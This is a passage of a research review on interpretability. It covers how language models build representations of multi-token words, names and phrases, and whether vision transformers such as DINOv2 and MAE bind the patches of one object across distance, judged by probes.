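ψ = [δ(q, 0) + Σ ± δ(t, i)] / (1 + 2n)

Here δ(t, i) is the drop from layer 1 to layer 9 in the probability that a probe at position t assigns to the correct token at position t + i. The sum covers every t in the sequence, with i = −1 and i = −2. It adds δ(t, i) if the token at t + i is inside the sequence and subtracts it if the token is outside. A high score therefore means that the probability drops for the sequence's own tokens but not for neighbouring ones.

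The score detects words poorly. In 500 Wikipedia articles, 44.9% of the sequences it selected for Llama-2-7b were multi-token words or names, but it found fewer than 2% of all multi-token words. For Llama-3-8b, only 5% of the selected sequences were words or names. Some of the others, such as "gold medalists", may be real units for the model, but there is no reference list to check them against. The average effect on the probes is therefore better evidence than the score for any single sequence.

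Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, found that models merge tokens into words even earlier. They copied activations between paired inputs and traced the assembly of English words in Llama2-7B to two stages within layer 1. Across twelve models, assembly took one to five layers in those with rotary position encoding and five to ten in those with learned position vectors.

Some of the pooling results fit this account. At three quarters of the depth, GPT-2 small lost 91.2 points on the task of naming a more general word when pooling used the mean, but only 1.9 when it kept the last token. For Qwen2.5-3B, the losses were 71.5 and 9.4. If the last token already represents the word, averaging it with leftover fragments should be worse than keeping it alone. But the word comes first in these prompts, so the mean may also do worse because it includes the first token, whose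 embedding is often unusually large. Llama3-8B instead lost more with the last token (37.3 points) than with the mean (24.4). At a quarter of the depth, Qwen2.5-3B lost 94.4 points when pooling kept the last token, although a model with rotary encoding should have assembled the word by then.

### Rebuilding a name from one vector

If the last token of a name represents the whole name, a model should be able to write out the name from that token's embedding. Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025), in *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, tested this by feeding the embedding back into the same model as if it were an input token, followed by one trained vector that prompts the model to write the name. They did not otherwise change the model.

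The best models reproduced up to 65% of the names exactly. The model Phi-2 reproduced only 9% of random three-token sequences from the same texts, using a vector trained for that purpose. A general ability to recall preceding tokens therefore can't explain the result. When the original text was also available, Phi-2 reproduced 93% of the names but only 19% of the random sequences, so it was far better at finding the boundaries of names than of arbitrary text.

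A name's frequency in a large sample of training text mattered more than its number of tokens. This suggests how erasure and reconstruction can both happen. The embedding may identify the name without listing its tokens, and the model can then spell a familiar name from memory. For rarer names, the last token often isn't enough, and the model has to copy the spelling from the text.

Morand and colleagues also compared the last token's embedding with the mean over all the name's tokens, which is what pooling uses. The mean was better for reproducing the name. At the input, before any layer had run, 51% of names could be reproduced from the mean, compared with 33% from the last token. Some errors showed that the mean had lost the order of the tokens, as when "ITALY" came back as "YALIT". But the last token was better for retrieving facts. A linear map trained on 50 landmarks could turn a landmark's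 last-token embedding into a representation of its country, from which the model generated the correct country name in 74% of cases. The mean performed worse. Averaging therefore preserves a name's tokens but loses information about the thing named, which makes it a questionable test of whether the model has formed the concept.

### Phrases with the same words

A model can memorise words and names as units, but it has to compose most phrases. In *Assessing Phrasal Representation and Composition in Transformers*, Yu and Ettinger (2020) asked whether models represent a phrase's meaning or only the words in it. They compared people's similarity ratings for pairs of two-word phrases with the cosine similarity of the phrases' embeddings in BERT, RoBERTa and three other models.

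Across all 3,345 pairs, the two measures agreed well. Yu and Ettinger then kept only the 410 pairs in which both phrases contain the same words in opposite order. People rated "adult female" and "female adult" as similar (0.81), but "law school" and "school law" much less so (0.38). These pairs correspond to board objects with equal token histograms. On the reversed pairs, the correlation between the two measures often dropped to about zero, and it stayed below 0.3 even when the phrases appeared in full sentences.

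Cosine similarity might miss information that a more flexible readout could find, so a small network was also trained to recognise paraphrases. In the controlled version of this test, every pair of phrases shared exactly half its words. For example, the network had to match "communication infrastructure" with "telecommunications infrastructure" but not with "data infrastructure". Accuracy was high without this control but at most about 60% with it, where guessing gives 50%.

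The models did well on an older test in which "horse ran" should be closer to "gallop" and "color ran" closer to "dissolve". But "horse" alone is probably closer to "gallop" than to "dissolve", so this test also needs a control for the effect of individual words. Yu and Ettinger found little evidence of composition beyond word content, but they tested models from 2018 and 2019 and did not intervene on the models' internals. A model could also use the difference between "law school" and "school law" without arranging its embeddings to match human ratings of similarity.

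### Measuring how tree-like a network is

Ferry and colleagues cite one study as contrary to their findings, writing that it found little evidence of compositionality in transformers trained by self-supervision (predicting parts of their own input). *Characterizing Intrinsic Compositionality in Transformers with Tree Projections* (Murty, Sharma and colleagues, 2022), the study they cite, mostly reports the opposite for networks trained on labelled outputs.

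Its method starts from a property of any network that builds sentences strictly from the bottom up, which is that the representation of "red apples" can't depend on the rest of the sentence. For each possible phrase p, Murty and colleagues compute

distance(p) = d(v, ṽ)

where v is the sum of the phrase's embeddings in the full sentence, ṽ is the same sum when the words can't attend to anything outside the phrase, and d is the cosine distance. They then search for the tree of nested phrases with the smallest total distance, which they call the tree projection. The network's tree score is the amount by which this total falls below the average for random trees.

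The researchers trained eight small networks to translate sentences into logical formulas or to carry out written instructions on lists. Seven became more tree-like during training. In two of the three datasets, their trees also moved closer to the correct grammar. That agreement is somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose the layer where they blocked attention by how well the resulting trees matched the grammar. On both datasets where they compared the two, the tree score predicted performance on new combinations of words better than ordinary test accuracy did.

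The contrary evidence comes from a side experiment with five networks that learned to fill in hidden words, a task close to the one on the boards. None of their trees moved towards the correct grammar. According to the paper's figure caption, two of the five networks became more tree-like, but the text implies three. Murty and colleagues limit the conclusion to small amounts of training data. Allen-Zhu and Li trained 12-layer transformers on much more text from artificial grammars, and those networks did develop representations of nested phrases.

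The two studies also measure different things. Training a network to fill in a hidden word rewards it for using all the surrounding context, so its embeddings of a phrase with a missing word should depend on the rest of the sentence. On the boards, the representation of a completely hidden face comes entirely from the torso and legs. By Murty and colleagues' measure, this dependence on context would count against a tree structure, even if the network had first built "person" from its visible parts.

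## Whether vision models group the parts of an object regardless of distance

A root object on the boards is three squares wide, so its tokens are never more than about 2.8 squares apart. In a photograph, the front and back of a bus can be 20 patches apart. If a vision model represents the bus independently of position, it should group those distant patches as readily as neighbouring ones.

### A probe for pairs of patches

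Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, trained probes to judge whether two patches belong to the same object. They used ADE20K, a dataset of photographs with outlined and labelled objects, and divided each photograph into 37 by 37 patches. Their best probe takes the embeddings x and y of two patches and computes

P(same object) = σ(xᵀWy + b)

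where xᵀWy is a weighted sum of the products of each number in x with each number in y, and σ turns the result into a probability. They call this a quadratic probe.

A linear probe scores each patch separately and adds the two scores, so it is poorly suited to detecting whether two patches belong to the same object. Suppose one number in the embedding is +1 for patches of a cat and −1 for patches of a dog. The sum is 2 for two cat patches, −2 for two dog patches and 0 for one of each, so no single threshold separates matching pairs from mixed ones. A quadratic probe can use the product, which is 1 for matching pairs and −1 for mixed ones. In DINOv2-Large, the quadratic probe outperformed all the others from the middle layers onward, including one that first predicted each patch's class and then compared the predictions.

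| Model | What its training rewards | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Large | consistent outputs for different views of an image | 90.2% |
| Supervised transformer | correct category labels | 84.2% |
| CLIP | matching images with their captions | 82.9% |
| Masked autoencoder (MAE) | reconstructing hidden patches | 76.3% |
| Always answering "different" | – | 72.6% |

Three other sizes of DINOv2 scored between 86.7% and 88.8%. Since the models share most of their architecture, Li and colleagues conclude that the ability comes from particular kinds of training.

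They also tested a rule that answers "same" whenever the distance between two patches is below a threshold. It was right 77.16% of the time, slightly more often than the probe on MAE. The paper calls this "patch embedding distance", but it says the rule captures statistics of the dataset, so it probably means distance in the image. Patches of the same object tend to be close together, so proximity is a useful clue even for a probe that has no information about objects.

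### Telling identical objects apart

Li and colleagues assume that an embedding is the sum of a feature part, such as colour and texture, and a binding part that marks which patches belong together. To isolate the binding part, they put four identical red cars in one image, all aligned the same way with the patch grid. Subtracting a patch's embedding on one car from the matching patch's embedding on another should roughly cancel the features. The differences between the first car and the other three formed three separate clusters in three dimensions, so the binding part appears to occupy a small subspace.

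Those dimensions may only encode where each car is. The paper proves that attention can treat two identical patches differently only if their position codes differ, so whatever separates the cars must ultimately come from position. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) also notes that location often distinguishes objects whose other features are all the same. In DINOv2-Large, patch coordinates became much harder to decode around layer 21, and the probe increasingly classified identical cars as one object in the later layers.

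This conflicts with the goal of removing position. A representation of "car" that is completely independent of position would be the same for all four cars, so it couldn't indicate which door belongs to which car. The object probes on the boards test what type of object a token belongs to, whereas the same-object probe tests whether tokens belong to the same individual object.

To test whether the binding part matters, Li and colleagues shuffled it among the patches at layer 18 of DINOv2-Large and retrained a linear readout that outlines objects. The overlap between predicted and true outlines of individual objects fell from 35.1% to 28.2%, and the training loss rose from 0.618 to 0.675. Replacing each patch's binding part with the average over its object raised the overlap to 37.0%. But computing this average required the true outlines, so it put some of the answer into the embeddings. Li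 and colleagues also report no control that shuffles an equally large, unrelated part of the embeddings, and they state that they did not establish a causal link between object binding and performance on downstream tasks.

### How the signal falls with distance

Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, used the same kind of probe to find out whether the signal depends on how far apart two patches are. The test considers only pairs from the same object, for which "same" is always the right answer, and fits the probe's probability with the curve

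P(same | d) = a·e^(−d/λ) + c

where d is the distance in patches. The floor, c, is the level that remains at long distances, and a is how far above the floor the curve would start at d = 0. Over each distance λ, the part above the floor shrinks to 37% of its previous size.

For DINOv3-Large on photographs from COCO, another dataset with outlined objects, the probability was 0.69 for the nearest pairs and 0.44 for pairs more than fifteen patches apart. The fitted λ was about 5.5 and the floor about 0.43. Singal doesn't report a, but if the nearest pairs are about two patches apart, then 0.69 = a·e^(−2/5.5) + 0.43 and a is about 0.37.

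| Distance in patches | Part above the floor | P(same) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.26 | 0.69 |
| 5.5 | 0.14 | 0.57 |
| 10 | 0.06 | 0.49 |
| 15 | 0.02 | 0.45 |
| 20 | 0.01 | 0.44 |

The part above the floor halves about every 3.8 patches, so almost nothing is left of it by fifteen.

Large objects contain more distant pairs than small ones, so an effect of size could look like an effect of distance. Singal therefore measured the decay separately for four ranges of object size in ADE20K. The curves were nearly the same. At distances below three patches, the probability was 0.74 in every range, and at 10 to 15 patches it was between 0.54 and 0.59. The comparison is weaker at long distances because a compact object of 16 patches is only four patches wide, so small objects contain distant pairs only if they are very thin or in several pieces.

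Without this control, accuracy on same-object pairs fell from 97.5% for objects of two to four patches to 61.6% for objects of 64 or more. Since the curves for different sizes nearly coincide, most of that fall probably comes from distance.

Singal also repeated the test with a simpler probe and with a small neural network. Every probe gave a lower probability for far pairs than for near pairs, but the drop in DINOv3 ranged from 0.19 to 0.44 depending on the probe. The paper therefore treats the decay as a property of the representation, but not any particular value of λ.

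Even that conclusion may be too strong, because all three probes were trained on equal numbers of same-object and different-object pairs that were not matched for distance. Each probe could therefore have learned to treat closeness as evidence that two patches belong to the same object. *Objects as Addresses* (Sabri, Bilodeau and colleagues, 2026) found that, for pairs of patches on COCO objects of the same category, proximity alone ranked a same-object pair above a different-object pair 79% of the time. Training the probes on pairs matched for distance would show how much of the decay remains.

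### What the decay implies about position

Singal describes the decay as "close to expected". Neighbouring patches have similar features, and any probe that relies on similarity will score them higher than distant ones, so an exponential curve isn't evidence of a special mechanism.

Given the decay, a high average accuracy is still weak evidence that an object's representation is independent of position. Random pairs from one object are mostly close together, so the average mostly reflects accuracy at short distances. The boards have the same limitation, since even opposite corners of a root object would fall within the nearest distance range in ADE20K.

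But the decay doesn't show that the model represents objects in a position-dependent form either. Distant parts of an object often look different, as a bus's wheel and roof do, and this could explain the decay. A model could also group patches equally well everywhere in the image while favouring close pairs. Singal doesn't identify the cause, but suggests altering the positional information to find it.

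People also find distant pairs harder. In *Human-like Object Grouping in Self-supervised Vision Transformers*, Adeli, Ahn and colleagues (2026) asked 72 students whether two dots on a photograph were on the same object. The students took longer to answer "same" correctly when the dots were further apart, although their overall accuracy was 90%. So weaker grouping over distance is compatible with seeing the object as a whole.

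Sabri and colleagues found more direct evidence that models use position to separate individual objects. In one DINOv2 attention head, the patches of one object tend to attend to a common region of the image. Identical copies of a zebra had different regions, and when the researchers moved one copy, its region moved with it. They then gave the query of a patch on one person the spatial component of a query from another person. The head's attention shifted to the second person, while random edits of the same size had almost no effect. Later heads still favoured the first person, so the edit controlled where this head attends but did not reassign the patch throughout the network.

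### Class, parts and the floor

Singal argues that the floor, which is more surprising than the decay, reflects an object's class. When two patches came from different objects, the probe failed to separate them 12 to 13 percentage points more often if the objects belonged to the same class. Matching the pairs for distance or object size hardly changed this gap. Using a threshold on embedding similarity instead of the probe gave a gap of only about five or six points, so similar features don't fully explain the probe's errors. The floor and the gap also tended to rise and fall together across layers, but this is weak evidence because there were only four layers per model.

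A floor of 0.43 is hard to interpret without the same measurement for distant patches from different objects. If patches from unrelated objects also scored 0.43, the floor would contain no information about objects. A test could compare distant pairs of patches from the same object, from two objects of the same class, and from objects of different classes. If the floor reflects class, the first two groups should score about the same, and higher than the third.

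One result fits this account poorly. On COCO, the same-class gap was 10.5 points overall but 27.8 points for objects smaller than 24 patches. Singal suggests that little grouping remains at long distances for class to influence. But if the floor is a class signal that does not depend on distance, the confusion should persist at those distances.

The probe also grouped parts with their wholes, such as a mug's handle with the mug, as often as it grouped two patches of the whole. This is weak evidence of a hierarchy. The handle belongs to the mug, so training should produce the answer "same object", and the result doesn't show that the model computes "mug" from "handle".

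### Why the masked autoencoder differs from the board network

Singal found almost no same-object signal in MAE, so there was little that could weaken with distance. The probe ranked same-object pairs above different-object pairs 54% of the time, where chance is 50%. Ferry and colleagues' network also learned by reconstructing hidden tokens, yet probes could identify its objects almost perfectly.

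Part of the contrast comes from how researchers test MAE. In *I Walk the Line*, Tartaglini and Lepori (2026) found that a quadratic probe on MAE reached 99.0% accuracy for images of two identical blobs placed close together. Scrambling the blobs' patches lowered accuracy to at most 87.3%, so the continuous outline helped. The table compares MAE with another model on each test.

| Test | MAE | Comparison | Chance or baseline |
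|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic probe, ADE20K (Li and colleagues) | 76.3% | DINOv2: 90.2% | 72.6% |
| Quadratic probe, COCO (Singal) | 0.54 | CLIP: 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Neural network probe, pairs matched for distance (Adeli and colleagues) | 80.7% | DINOv2: 89.0% | 50% |
| Quadratic probe, identical blobs (Tartaglini and Lepori) | 99.0% | DINOv2: 98.7% | about 50% |
| Similarity of embeddings, pairs matched for category and offset (Sabri and colleagues) | 0.61 | DINOv2: 0.57 | 0.50 |
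| Attention in the selected head, same pairs (Sabri and colleagues) | 0.77 | DINOv2: 0.74 | 0.50 |

The first two tests used larger versions of MAE than the others, and Singal probed only one layer per model. MAE can evidently separate individual objects, at least in its attention, but a quadratic probe can't easily recover this information from its embeddings of natural photographs.

Several differences between MAE and the board network could explain the rest of the contrast. One is the probe's task. On the boards, the probe distinguishes ten familiar types of object, while in photographs it has to match patches of individual objects it has never seen, including several of the same type. A position-free code for "face" would be enough for the first task but not for the second if the image contained two faces.

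The objects also differ in how useful they are for predicting hidden content. On the boards, the object and the place within it determine a hidden token exactly, while in a photograph, nearby colour and texture may be enough to fill much of a gap. *Self-Guided Masked Autoencoder* (2025) reports that MAE groups patches by these visual patterns. *A Survey on Masked Autoencoder for Self-supervised Learning in Vision and Beyond* (2022) describes a popular explanation along the same lines, that reconstructing individual patches does little to make a network learn their meaning.

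A third difference is where the network does the reconstruction. As *A Review on Objective-Driven Artificial Intelligence* (2023) explains, MAE's training hides about 75% of the patches and gives the encoder only the visible ones. A smaller decoder, which researchers discard after training, fills in the rest. The board network both encodes the visible tokens and reconstructs the hidden ones, and probes could read composites only from the hidden tokens. The corresponding embeddings in MAE exist only in the decoder, which the same-object probes don't test. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because root objects on the boards were also readable from visible tokens.

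Finally, the board network keeps position in a separate table, whereas MAE adds it to the embeddings, where it may obscure information about objects.

No experiment has yet separated these explanations, but two small ones would help. Researchers could place two copies of the same object on a board and train a probe to tell which tokens belong to the same copy. If the probe failed, the difference in the question would explain much of the contrast. They could also keep MAE's decoder and apply the same-object probe to its embeddings of hidden patches.
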